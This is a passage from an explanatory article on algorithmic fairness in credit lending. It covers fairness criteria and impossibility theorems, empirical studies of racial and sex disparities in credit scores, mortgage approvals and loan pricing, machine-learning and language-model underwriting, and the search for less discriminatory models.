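In group A, p is 0.885, the PPV is 825/900 and the TPR is 0.932. The formula gives 7.70 × 0.091 × 0.932 = 0.652, which matches the table. The first factor, p/(1 − p), is 7.70 for group A and 4.13 for group B. If the two groups had the same PPV and the same TPR, group A's FPR would therefore have to be 1.86 times group B's. A lender that approves at least some people who would repay can equalize all three rates only if the groups have the same base rate or if it approves nobody who would default. The second condition is unrealistic, since 5% of people default even in the invented lender's low band.

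Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about scores, before anyone applies a cut-off. They combined a stricter form of calibration, in which 15% of the people given a score of 15% must default, with two "balance" conditions. People who would repay must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who would default. The invented lender fails both conditions, because its average estimated risk for people who would repay is 10.3% in group A and 17.0% in group B, and for people who would default it is 21.1% and 29.6%.

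The conflict follows from the average scores. Let m₀ be the average score of people who would repay, m₁ the average score of people who would default, and d the group's default rate. The group's average score is then m₀ + d(m₁ − m₀). If m₀ and m₁ are the same in both groups, the groups' average scores differ by (m₁ − m₀) times the difference in default rates. Calibration requires the average scores to differ by the full difference in default rates, which is 8 points for the invented lender. So either the default rates are equal or m₁ − m₀ = 1, which means every defaulter has a score of 100% and everyone else 0%.

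Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups' default rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The result applies to human judgment as much as to algorithms.

Philosophers have looked for weaker conditions that avoid the conflict. Base rate tracking requires only that the groups' average scores differ by as much as their default rates. The argument above relies only on this condition, and *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) confirms that the conflict remains. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a different weakening of calibration, called Spanning, that can be satisfied together with equalized odds in nontrivial cases. A lender using Spanning would have to accept that the same score could mean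 different default rates in different groups.

A lender can keep its estimates calibrated and still equalize the error rates of its decisions without contradicting these theorems. The invented lender could deny 120 of the 300 middle-band applicants from group A, chosen by lot, and approve 54 of the 300 high-band applicants from group B. It would then approve about 82% of creditworthy applicants and 50% of would-be defaulters in each group. But it would refuse some applicants with a 15% risk of default while lending to others with a 40% risk. The gap in PPV would also grow from 2.4 to 5.5 points, and approval rates would still differ slightly, at 78% and 75%.

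### The case for equal approval rates

Demographic parity is the only one of the four criteria that does not depend on repayment records. This is an advantage when those records are missing or unreliable, or when past discrimination caused the difference in default rates. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) criticizes the criterion but accepts that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

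*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raises two objections to demographic parity. A lender can satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, which may happen by accident if the lender has little data on the second group. Demographic parity also rules out perfect prediction when the groups repay at different rates. If the invented lender knew exactly who would repay, it would approve 88.5% of group A and 80.5% of group B. To satisfy demographic parity, it would have to deny some people it knew would repay or approve some it knew would default.

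### The case for equal error rates

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds as replacements. Both allow perfect prediction. The main argument for them is about who should bear the burden of a lender's uncertainty. The hypothetical lender denies 60 people from group A and 180 from group B who would have repaid, because it cannot tell them apart from the defaulters in the high band. Equal opportunity would shift more of that burden to the lender, which, unlike the applicants, can reduce the uncertainty by collecting better data.

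Hardt and colleagues drew their evidence from the 301,536 credit records that the Federal Reserve Board had studied. With a cut-off score of 620 for everyone, Black people who did not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who did not default. When the researchers set separate cut-offs to achieve demographic parity, the pattern reversed. The scores were also less accurate for minority groups.

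There is also a moral argument for equalized odds, based on John Rawls's idea of equality of opportunity, under which people who make the same effort should have the same prospects. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) shows that equalized odds matches this idea if repaying a loan is the measure of effort. That assumption is doubtful in credit, because borrowers who lose their jobs when a factory closes default more often, however hard they try.

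Equal opportunity also has a practical difficulty. To raise group B's TPR to 93.2%, the invented lender would have to approve about 209 of group B's high-band applicants while denying all 100 of group A's. It could instead lower group A's TPR to 77.6% by denying 162 middle-band applicants it would otherwise approve, but this would help nobody in group B. Equalized odds is more demanding. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that it makes a lender classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the group that is hardest to predict.

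### The case for calibration

If a score is not calibrated, a lender that treats people with the same score alike holds them to different standards. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) makes this point about loan approvals. In the earlier example of applicants with short credit histories, the group-blind model overstated group B's risk, so the lender turned away 100 people it could have lent to at a profit.

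Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that calibration is all that fairness requires, because people do not think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring decisions unfairly biased. A more damaging objection is that a lender can discriminate with calibrated scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by postcode, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each postcode default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can use them to refuse nearly all Black applicants.

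The invented lender could do something similar by merging its middle and high bands for group B only. Those 700 people default at an average rate of 25.7%, so giving each of them a score of 25.7% would be accurate on average. The lender would then deny all of them, including 400 whose risk is only 15%, while approving people from group A who also have a 15% risk. Calibration therefore protects applicants only if the lender also uses the relevant information it has about each of them.

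### The argument against equalizing error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. Inframarginality distorts error rates as well as default rates, so a difference in error rates between groups does not show that the lender used a double standard. The lender generally has to use a different cut-off for each group to remove that difference.

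In their example from the COMPAS data, if 25% were the best cut-off for detaining defendants before trial, the least harmful way to equalize false positive rates would be to use 17% for one racial group and 31% for the other. Both groups would then face the wrong cut-off. To achieve equal opportunity, the invented lender would approve 209 more people from group B, and 84 of them would default. Borrowers who default pay fees and penalties and find it harder to borrow again.

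Error rates can also become more equal without anyone being treated better. When Corbett-Davies and Goel made Black defendants' risk scores less accurate, the two groups' false positive rates became equal only once those scores were barely better than chance. Changes in who applies can have a similar effect. If 1,000 more low-band people from group B applied to the invented lender, the group's TPR would rise from 77.6% to 89.7%, but the lender would still deny the same 180 creditworthy people.

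One reply is that the lender's cut-off is not necessarily best for borrowers. The 20% figure comes from what the lender earns and loses, and someone with a 60% chance of repaying may be better off with the loan. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues more broadly that most definitions of algorithmic bias treat it as a departure from profit maximization, and that researchers should instead study how automated decisions affect people's welfare. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that a bank's best cut-off may differ from society's. They answer that society's cut-off should still apply to everyone, which would be a reason to approve more high-band applicants from both groups.

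Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness, but is not unfair in itself. In group A, the invented lender approves 75 people who default and denies 60 who would have repaid. In group B, the numbers are 75 and 180. This difference would justify asking whether the lender could find better information about people in the high band. If it could identify everyone in that band who would repay, it would approve all 240 of them, and the gap in TPR would disappear.

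Incomplete information might not narrow the gap, so Hardt and colleagues are too optimistic if they expect every improvement in accuracy to narrow it. But they present their criteria as a way to find problems that need closer study, not as proof either way. Corbett-Davies and Goel's objections are much weaker against that use than against a legal requirement to equalize error rates.

Hardt and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to all four criteria. They construct two cases in which the score, the group and repayment are statistically related in exactly the same way. In one, the score combines an applicant's financial record with group membership. In the other, it measures only wealth, which directly affects repayment and differs between the groups. Many people would object to the first score and accept the second, but no test based only on scores, groups and outcomes can distinguish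 them, so an examiner also has to look at the inputs.

### Treating similar people alike

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. In 2012, Dwork and colleagues proposed that similar people should have similar chances of a good outcome. For loans, this means that

|P(D = 1 | x) − P(D = 1 | x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

for any two applicants with records x and x′, where d measures how different they are. The best argument for it is that a group average can hide unfair treatment of particular people. The equalized odds policy above, for example, would decide by lot which middle-band applicants in group A get a loan.

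Choosing d is difficult. Two applicants may have the same income but different savings, and someone has to decide how much the savings matter. Estimated risk is the obvious choice for a lender, but then any error or bias in the estimates becomes part of the definition of fairness. A strict cut-off also violates the rule, because it approves an applicant with a 19.9% risk and denies one with a 20.1% risk.

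Trying to satisfy group criteria can make this problem worse. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) finds in experiments that there is a trade-off between meeting the usual group criteria and giving people with the same risk the same decision. In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, Small, Sokol and colleagues trace part of the conflict to adjustments that change abruptly from one score to the next.

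### How hard it is to qualify after a denial

Two people denied the same loan may face very different tasks if they want to reapply. One might need $200 more income and the other $400. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, propose that the average effort needed to qualify should be the same for the rejected applicants in each group. They define a person's effort as the smallest value of

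√(w₁δ₁² + w₂δ₂² + …)

for which the model would approve the application. Each δ is a change to one fact about the applicant, such as income or debt, and each w is a weight for how hard that fact is to change. Facts that applicants cannot change have enormous weights. A second version takes account of knock-on effects, such as a higher income reducing the ratio of debt to income.

Fang and colleagues tested the idea on 9,195 mortgages from 2018. Women and men had nearly identical default rates and credit scores, but the women had lower incomes. Even when the model satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds or predictive parity, the women it rejected needed more effort on average to qualify than the men it rejected. Penalizing this gap during training reduced it by more than 50%, and by more than 90% in the version with knock-on effects. That version also predicted less accurately. The data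 contained only loans that lenders had made, so the "rejected" applicants were borrowers whom the model would have turned down.

For a logistic regression, effort is the distance between an applicant's score and the cut-off, measured in log-odds and divided by a constant. The criterion is therefore met when rejected applicants from each group fall equally far short on average. Everyone the invented lender rejects has the same 40% risk, so it would pass with such a model even though it rejects three times as many people from group B. Fang and colleagues warn that a gap between groups does not prove unfair treatment, since one group's rejected applicants may be riskier.

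The weights matter too. For one applicant with an income of $92,000, the model produced several routes to approval. One required about $7,000 more income and another about $99,000 more, along with smaller changes to the applicant's credit score and debts. The measured effort was almost the same for both, 0.159 and 0.160, though few applicants would consider them equally hard.

### Comparing rankings of errors

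The approval and error-rate criteria depend on the lender's cut-off. To avoid this dependence, Atif and Giudici rank all applicants by how far the model's prediction was from the actual outcome, and check whether one group's errors are concentrated in a different part of the ranking. They tested four models on 446,902 mortgage applications from New York in 2017. For every model, the errors of the two racial groups were distributed more differently than chance would explain.

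Those models predicted whether lenders had denied the application, so the results show how well a model reproduces past decisions, not how well it predicts default. The raw fairness score can also mislead when one group is much smaller. In a simulation where the minority made up 10% of applicants, the score improved after Atif and Giudici deliberately made the minority's predictions worse, but their statistical test still detected the problem.

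A calibrated model can fail this kind of comparison just because the groups have different mixes of risk. The outcome for someone with a 40% risk is harder to predict than for someone with a 5% risk. The invented lender's average error is 18 percentage points for group A and 27 for group B only because more of group B is in the high-risk band.

### How the criteria relate to the law

Demographic parity resembles the first step of a disparate impact case, but the law forbids only unjustified disparities. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* stresses that even the four-fifths rule, which tolerates some difference, is a crude test, not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. Calibration is closer to the second step, because a lender can justify its model by showing that its predictions are accurate for each group.

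Error-rate criteria have no close legal equivalent. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) relates them to indirect discrimination because more frequent mistakes about one group harm its members. A European court, however, would ask whether the lender's rule was justified, and equal error rates would not settle that. A lender that used separate cut-offs by race to equalize error rates would commit disparate treatment in the United States and direct discrimination in the European Union. Hellman argues that American law restricts the use of protected characteristics less than many people assume, but Regulation B expressly bars all of them except age from credit scoring systems.

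Individual fairness resembles the ban on direct discrimination because both concern how people in similar situations are treated. Effort-based criteria go beyond the legal duty to give rejected applicants reasons. They require approval to take equal effort for rejected applicants in every group, which neither ECOA nor EU law requires.

No American or EU credit statute adopts any of these criteria by name. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), a law review article, argues against calls for new fairness rules on the grounds that existing discrimination law already addresses most of the same issues. The EU's AI Act lets providers choose the metric, so the invented lender's model would pass if the lender chose calibration and fail if it chose equal opportunity with a limit of 10 percentage points.

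## What produces group disparities in real credit models

The invented lender's approval gap arises only because more of group B falls in the high-risk band. Gaps in real models can have three other causes. The models may predict less well for some groups because the records on those groups are less informative. They may overestimate or underestimate a group's risk. Newer, more flexible models may also find patterns that raise the estimated risk of one group and lower that of another. These causes call for different remedies. For example, better records would help a lender distinguish between people it now lumps together, but they would not remove a real difference in default rates.

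### Different default rates

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. It used the race people reported to the Census Bureau rather than estimating it from names or addresses.

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average credit score in 2020 | 621 | 670 | 719 | 746 |
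| At least 90 days late on a bill or debt in the past four years, at age 30 | 73% | 50% | 36% | 20% |

To find out what explains these gaps, the researchers reweighted the data on Black people so that their credit files resembled those of White people in one respect after another. Matching the use of other people's credit cards, such as a parent's, accounted for 12% of the gap in scores, and matching late payments for another 65%. Worse loan offers are unlikely to be the main reason for the early missed payments, because many of these were on phone and utility bills, which have standard terms. Access to a first account does not explain the gaps, since 94% of Black Americans have a credit file by age 30, compared with 91% of all Americans.

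Income and wealth together explain at most about a third of the gaps in repayment, and the gaps persist even among people who consistently earn more than $300,000 a year. Where people grew up seems to matter more. Bakker and colleagues compared children who moved at different ages and estimated that childhood exposure to a place accounts for more than half of the differences in repayment between hometowns. Their evidence that the same is true of racial gaps is only suggestive.

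These figures cover the whole population and every kind of bill, so they overstate the difference a lender would see among the people it approves. At the online lender that Coots and colleagues audited, 13.4% of Black borrowers and 10.7% of White borrowers defaulted.

### Mortgage decisions by people and by algorithms

Most American mortgage lenders run applications through automated underwriting systems from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which buy or insure mortgages. The systems recommend whether to approve a loan and are not allowed to use race or neighborhood. An underwriter at the lender then makes the final decision.

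*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) covers nearly 9 million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. The table gives the difference from the White denial rate in percentage points.

| Applicants compared | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 3.1 |
| Those with the same automated recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
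| Those who also have similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loans | 2 | 1 |

If lenders had followed the automated recommendations, the gap between Black and White applicants would still have been about 9 points. Black applicants' credit scores were on average about 40 points lower than White applicants' scores.

The last 2 points could reflect discrimination or risks that the data did not record, such as a lack of savings. Bhutta and colleagues found two signs of unrecorded risks. Automated systems, which cannot use race, turned down Black applicants 1.5 points more often than White applicants who looked the same in the data. Among the 100 largest lenders, those that were stricter with White applicants had larger unexplained gaps, while the gaps at the least strict lenders were close to zero. Some of the 2-point gap may still be discrimination. A study of lending in the early 1990s found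 an unexplained gap of about 8 points, so disparate treatment in mortgage approvals appears to have become much less common.

The study provides little evidence on disparate impact because it takes the lenders' criteria as given. Many lenders impose stricter standards than the automated systems recommend. According to the study, these standards can fall more heavily on minority applicants and may be hard to justify when the government bears most of the risk.

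That guarantee also makes mortgage prices informative, since a lender has little reason to charge more for a risk it does not bear. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher interest rates on government-backed mortgages than other borrowers of equivalent risk, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. Automation did not reliably remove the gap, since online lenders had similar disparities on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, though smaller ones on some FHA loans.

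Later work has questioned how much of this is discrimination. Some borrowers pay an upfront fee for a lower rate, and groups differ in how often they do so. Using newer data, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained gaps of only 0.01 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.02 for Hispanic borrowers, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. They also criticized Bartlett and colleagues' separate estimate that minority applicants face denial rates 7 to 10 percentage points higher, because the estimate did not adjust for credit scores.

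### Noisier data on some groups

A score is noisy if it often differs from a person's true risk, even when it is right on average. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson measured noise in a common credit score, using the credit records of 50 million people. Among mortgage applicants, the score's AUC was 7% lower for minorities than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

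The model might cause the gap in accuracy between groups, because it applies one formula to everyone and learns mostly from the majority. Blattner and Nelson tested this by training their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit file. They tried fitting a separate model for each group, and also giving each group equal weight in a shared model. Neither change narrowed the gap much, with either logistic regression or machine learning.

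Differences in the content of the files mattered more, explaining about half of the gap in accuracy. The score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a past default of 90 days or more, which makes future repayment harder to predict.

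Most of the rest of the gap came from people who had never defaulted. Adding payday loan records did not narrow the gap, though these loans are a possible reason for it because payday lenders do not report to the main credit agencies. The researchers suggest that minority and low-income workers may have less stable earnings, which would make a first default harder to predict.

Noise always costs a lender money, but it can raise or lower the number of approvals. Suppose that half of the invented lender's group B applicants, spread evenly across the risk bands, have credit files too thin for the lender to sort them by risk, and that nobody in group A does. The lender must treat all 500 of these people as having their average risk of 19.5%. This is just below its 20% cut-off, so it approves them all and expects to earn 2,500 on them, instead of the 32,500 it would expect if it could sort them.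 If those in the high band defaulted at 45% instead of 40%, the average would be 21% and the lender would refuse all 500, including 150 people whose risk is only 5%.

In the mortgage market, noise in credit scores seems to reduce approvals for minorities. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for everyone would shrink the gap in approval rates by up to half. The estimate comes from a simulated market in which risks and errors follow bell curves and lenders do not adjust their prices, so it is less certain than the difference in AUC.

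Bakker and colleagues found that Black 30-year-olds had an average of 10 accounts and White 30-year-olds 11. This does not necessarily contradict the evidence on thin files, because two groups with similar averages could still have different shares of people with only one or two accounts. The two studies also cover different people, since Blattner and Nelson looked only at mortgage applicants and combined all minorities into one group.

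### The missing outcomes of denied applicants

Many studies of credit models leave out denied applicants because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. This can distort comparisons between groups, because lenders may have screened one group more strictly or with better information.

Credit modelers use the term reject inference for estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson did this for mortgages by looking at applicants' other debts. They counted someone as rejected if a mortgage lender had checked the person's credit and no new mortgage appeared within nine months. More than 90% of applicants had some other loan or card, so the researchers could see whether the rejected ones fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the next two years. Among people who did get mortgages, this measure was closely related to mortgage default.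 It is an imperfect substitute because rejected applicants never had to make the mortgage payments.

Their second method used the timing of bank examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act. Banks lend more freely just before an examination, so some applicants get loans they would otherwise have narrowly missed. These applicants' repayment records show how risky people near the cut-off are, but not how risky people far below it are.

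A lender can also approve a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally deny. If the invented lender did this for 20 high-band applicants, it would expect to lose 4,000. Even if exactly 40% of them defaulted, the 95% margin of error on the default rate would be about 21 points, so the lender could not rule out that the band was profitable. With 100 applicants, the margin would fall to about 10 points, but the expected loss would rise to 20,000.

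A lender's mistake can perpetuate itself when the lender has no evidence of whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. If it wrongly rejects people with thin credit files as bad risks, it will never see them repay, and they will not build up the records that would change its estimate.

### Miscalibrated scores

Bakker and colleagues tested the calibration of a common credit score by checking what share of people with a score of 650 in 2016 fell at least 90 days behind over the next four years. The share was 61% for Black people, 52% for Hispanic people, 47% for White people and 39% for Asian people. The score therefore underestimated risk for Black people relative to White people. It also underestimated risk for people from poor families relative to those from rich ones.

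VantageScore Solutions, which develops the score, reported in 2022 that it was not biased in this way. The company did not know individuals' race and used the racial makeup of their postcodes instead. When Bakker and colleagues repeated the analysis that way, the difference largely disappeared, so the choice of data explains most of the disagreement. They note that a 2024 version of Blattner and Nelson's paper found no such miscalibration among mortgage applicants, who have higher scores than the general population.

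Noise and different default rates can together produce miscalibration. Suppose half the people in each of the invented lender's groups have thin files, again spread evenly across the bands. A group-blind model would estimate a 15.5% risk of default for all 1,000 of these people, but 11.5% of those from group A and 19.5% of those from group B would default. The model would underestimate group B's risk even with no faulty records or biased formula. Miscalibration can also go the other way, as it did for the invented applicants with short credit histories.

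The same score can look biased against Black people by another standard, because Black people had lower initial scores than other people with the same later repayment record. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem predicts this conflict between standards when default rates differ.

### An audit of an online lender

Coots and colleagues examined how miscalibration affects prices at a large American online platform that makes unsecured personal loans. Software makes every approval and pricing decision there. The researchers had the repayment records of 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and every variable the platform used to estimate risk. They applied Becker's profit test by comparing the annual rate of return on each group's loans.

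| Borrowers | Annual return | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% | 13.4% | 20.2% |
| Hispanic | 8.3–8.8% | 12.4% | 20.3% |
| White | 8.3–8.8% | 10.7% | 19.4% |
| Asian | 8.3–8.8% | 10.6% | 19.1% |
| Men | 8.3% | 11.8% | 19.7% |
| Women | 9.1% | 10.5% | 19.6% |

Black borrowers defaulted more often than Hispanic borrowers but paid slightly less for their loans. Women defaulted less often than men but paid almost the same. Black borrowers and men therefore got relatively cheap loans for their risk, and women got relatively expensive ones.

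The platform would not release its risk scores, so the researchers trained a substitute machine-learning model on the platform's variables, without race or sex, and tested it on loans not used in training. The model was well calibrated for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men. It clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk and slightly overestimated women's.

The platform's real model may have worked differently, but its prices suggest the same errors. A lender that prices by risk should charge similar interest rates to borrowers it considers equally risky. Yet at any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

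Coots and colleagues could not establish why the errors arose. They suggested that borrowers with similar finances may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends when money is short. Bakker and colleagues found some evidence that people receive such help, but doubted that it could explain most of the racial gap in repayment.

### Risk aversion and shopping

Risk aversion does not explain why the platform earned lower returns on loans to Black borrowers and men. The platform aims for higher returns on riskier loans, and its loss rates on loans to these groups were among the highest. Its own profit targets for them were also among the highest, so loans to them should have been more profitable.

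Another possibility is that Black borrowers and men shop around more and accept only good offers. Only about 15% of approved applicants took the platform's loan, so differences in who accepted could have affected its profits. The researchers used the 2019 loans to estimate how returns depended on risk, loan size and interest rate. They then predicted returns for people the platform approved between 2021 and 2023, as if everyone had accepted the loan they first requested. Predicted returns were still lower on loans to Black borrowers and men. This test assumes that people who turned down offers would have repaid like similar people who accepted, which nobody can check.

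The audit is also limited to one company's prices and does not test its denials. Errors in the BISG estimates of race may have made the racial gap look smaller than it was. Within those limits, the evidence on prices is strong because it comes from actual payments and the platform's full set of variables. The evidence that miscalibration caused the gaps is good but less direct.

### Why the platform cannot simply correct its model

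Coots and colleagues trained a second model that also used estimated race and sex, and its estimates were well calibrated for every group. They calculated how decisions would change if the platform adopted it.

| Applicants | Change in approval rate (percentage points) | Change in average interest rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 | +0.8 |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | About +1 | Little change |
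| Men | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Women | +1.5 | Little change |

The platform cannot legally use this model because Regulation B bars scoring systems from using race or sex, so the correction would be disparate treatment. But if the platform keeps the blind model, women will keep paying more than their risk justifies. Coots and colleagues say this could amount to disparate impact, if ECOA still allows such claims.

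The platform could look for a lawful variable that explains why women default less often than the model predicts. The researchers note that nobody knows what that variable is or how hard it would be to collect. The platform also has little commercial reason to search for one, because adding race and sex raised the model's AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667. AUC measures only how well the model ranks borrowers by risk, so it can miss errors in the model's estimate of a group's average risk.

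Accurate pricing would also help women, but Black applicants would get fewer loans at higher prices, although the law protects both groups. The ban on using race and sex prevents both changes. Someone who thinks fair lending means charging people according to their risk should welcome both, while someone who thinks the law exists to improve the position of disadvantaged groups has reason to want only the one that helps women.

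### More flexible models

Unlike a simple logistic regression, machine-learning models can find risks that depend on a combination of facts, such as a high debt that is dangerous only at a low income. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) asked in *Predictably Unequal?* who gains when mortgage lenders switch from logistic regression to machine learning.

In an early version of the study, which they summarized on VoxEU, the researchers used about 10 million mortgages made between 2009 and 2013 and left race out of both kinds of model. Machine learning lowered the estimated risk for about 65% of White and Asian borrowers but only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. In a simulated market, switching to machine learning widened racial gaps in interest rates but helped disadvantaged groups get loans.

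The invented lender shows how both can happen at once. Suppose its old scorecard could not distinguish the middle band from the high band. The scorecard would give all 1,100 people in those bands an estimated risk of 24.1%, and the lender would refuse them. A more flexible model separates the two bands.

| | Group A, old model | Group B, old model | Group A, new model | Group B, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
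| Average estimated risk | 12.6% | 18.4% | 11.5% | 19.5% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 30% | 90% | 70% |

The gap in estimated risk grows from 5.7 points to 8, so a lender that set everyone's price by risk would charge the groups more unequally. But the gap in approval rates shrinks from 30 points to 20, because 400 people in group B turn out to be acceptable risks.

Flexible models might also infer a borrower's race from other data. To measure this, the researchers first added race to the simple model and then switched to machine learning. Adding race accounted for less than 10% of the total gain in accuracy, so they concluded that the models were mostly finding real patterns in risk. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small gain in accuracy can come with a sizable change for one group. In the audit of the online platform, adding race and sex barely changed accuracy but would have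 cut approvals of Black applicants by 3 points.

Later studies have been more favorable to machine learning. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) compared a machine-learning model with a widely used credit score and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. The model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better, and it improved these borrowers' standing. Atif and Giudici cite a 2021 British study in which machine learning predicted default better than traditional scorecards without systematically making outcomes less fair.

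Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Fuster and colleagues gave a simple and a complex model the same data on people who already had mortgages, while Albanesi and Vamossy measured their model against a commercial score. The conflict with Blattner and Nelson is harder to resolve. Their machine-learning models performed about as well as a commercial score and left the gap in accuracy between groups almost unchanged, which suggests that better methods cannot make up for thin credit files. Their study covered only mortgage applicants, so machine learning may help more with people who have not yet applied for a mortgage.

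### Language models as underwriters

A lender could also ask a general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to decide on an application. Such a model has learned from text rather than from the lender's repayment records, so its answers can reflect associations between race and credit that are unrelated to the applicants' risk.

*AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024) reports that Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang tested leading commercial language models on mortgage applications that were identical except for the applicant's race. The models consistently recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants. Instructing the models to avoid bias reduced the disparities.

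The applications differed only in race, so only race can explain the gap. None of the four causes above can produce such a gap, because a group-blind model gives identical applications the same result. The invented lender would show no gap on this test, even though its approval rates differ by 20 points between groups.

A lender that let a language model penalize Black applicants in this way would risk liability for disparate treatment. Leaving race out of the application might not be enough, since names, addresses and schools could still reveal it. The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gap may differ in current models. A lender would need to repeat the test on the exact model and instructions it planned to use, and again after each update.

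A language model that passed that test could still estimate credit risk poorly, so the lender would have to check its estimates against actual defaults in each group. The lender probably also could not let the model use age the way a scorecard may, because Regulation B's exception for age covers only systems built from data on past applicants.

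## Searching for a less discriminatory model

A lender with an accurate, well-justified model can still lose a disparate impact case if the challenger shows that another model would serve the lender's aim with a smaller disparity. There is little law on how to find such a less discriminatory alternative (LDA). Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, note that courts rarely get as far as considering LDAs and that regulators usually settle before discussing them in any detail. Lenders and researchers have had to work out for themselves how to search, when to stop and how good an alternative has to be.

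### Why equally accurate models treat people differently

Developers who train a model twice on the same data often get two different models, because training involves chance. The result can depend on which records they hold back for testing, or on the random seed, a number that fixes the algorithm's arbitrary choices. The two models may make the same number of mistakes, but about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

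Suppose the invented lender must estimate applicants' risk bands from their credit files. It trains two models, and each one misclassifies 100 middle-band applicants as high-band, so the lender would deny them under either model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly denied from group A | 20 | 80 |
| Wrongly denied from group B | 80 | 20 |
| Approval rate, group A | 88% | 82% |
| Approval rate, group B | 62% | 68% |
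| Adverse impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Expected profit | 165,000 | 165,000 |

Model 1 and Model 2 earn the same profit, but the gap is 26 percentage points under Model 1 and 14 under Model 2. However, Model 2 narrows the gap by moving mistakes from one group to the other. It approves 60 more people from group B than Model 1 does, and 60 fewer from group A.

Hays and colleagues found similar variation when they retrained models thousands of times. The gap in selection rates often differed by about 20 points between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually differed by less than 5.

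*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes from multiplicity that nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative, and that businesses should have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find it. "Nearly every" may be too strong for lenders with very good data. The invented lender's original classifier puts everyone in the right band and earns 170,000, the maximum possible with that information, so any change to its decisions would reduce its earnings. Multiplicity helps lenders whose models fall short of that maximum. Hays and colleagues expect models trained on larger samples to vary less.

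A lender might also argue that groups with different default rates cannot have equal approval rates without some loss of accuracy. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that this is true only of extremely accurate models. They measure a model's usefulness as U = TPR − λ × FPR, where λ is the weight the lender gives to approving people who default. In principle, a rule with equal approval rates can be at least as useful as the lender's model if

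U ≤ 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (r₁ − r₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and who would default, and r₁ and r₂ are the groups' repayment rates, where r₁ is the higher rate.

For the invented lender, λ is 0.73 and the limit is 0.95, but its model's U is only 0.50. If the lender knew exactly who would repay, it would earn 338,000 and have an 8-point gap in approval rates. It could close that gap by denying 80 creditworthy people from group A, which would reduce its profit by 16,000 to 322,000. The lender therefore cannot claim that equal approval rates are mathematically incompatible with its actual profit of 170,000. But the formula does not help it find a better model, because nobody knows in advance exactly who will repay.

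### Three ways to search

The oldest method is drop-one analysis. The lender removes one variable, retrains the model and checks whether the disparity has fallen without much loss of accuracy. It then puts the variable back and tries the next one. The method works when a single variable adds a lot to the disparity but little to the prediction, as the applicant's district does once the lender knows the risk bands. It works badly when many variables carry the same information. In the earlier shopping example, removing one of the 25 products leaves 24 others that reveal a customer's sex.

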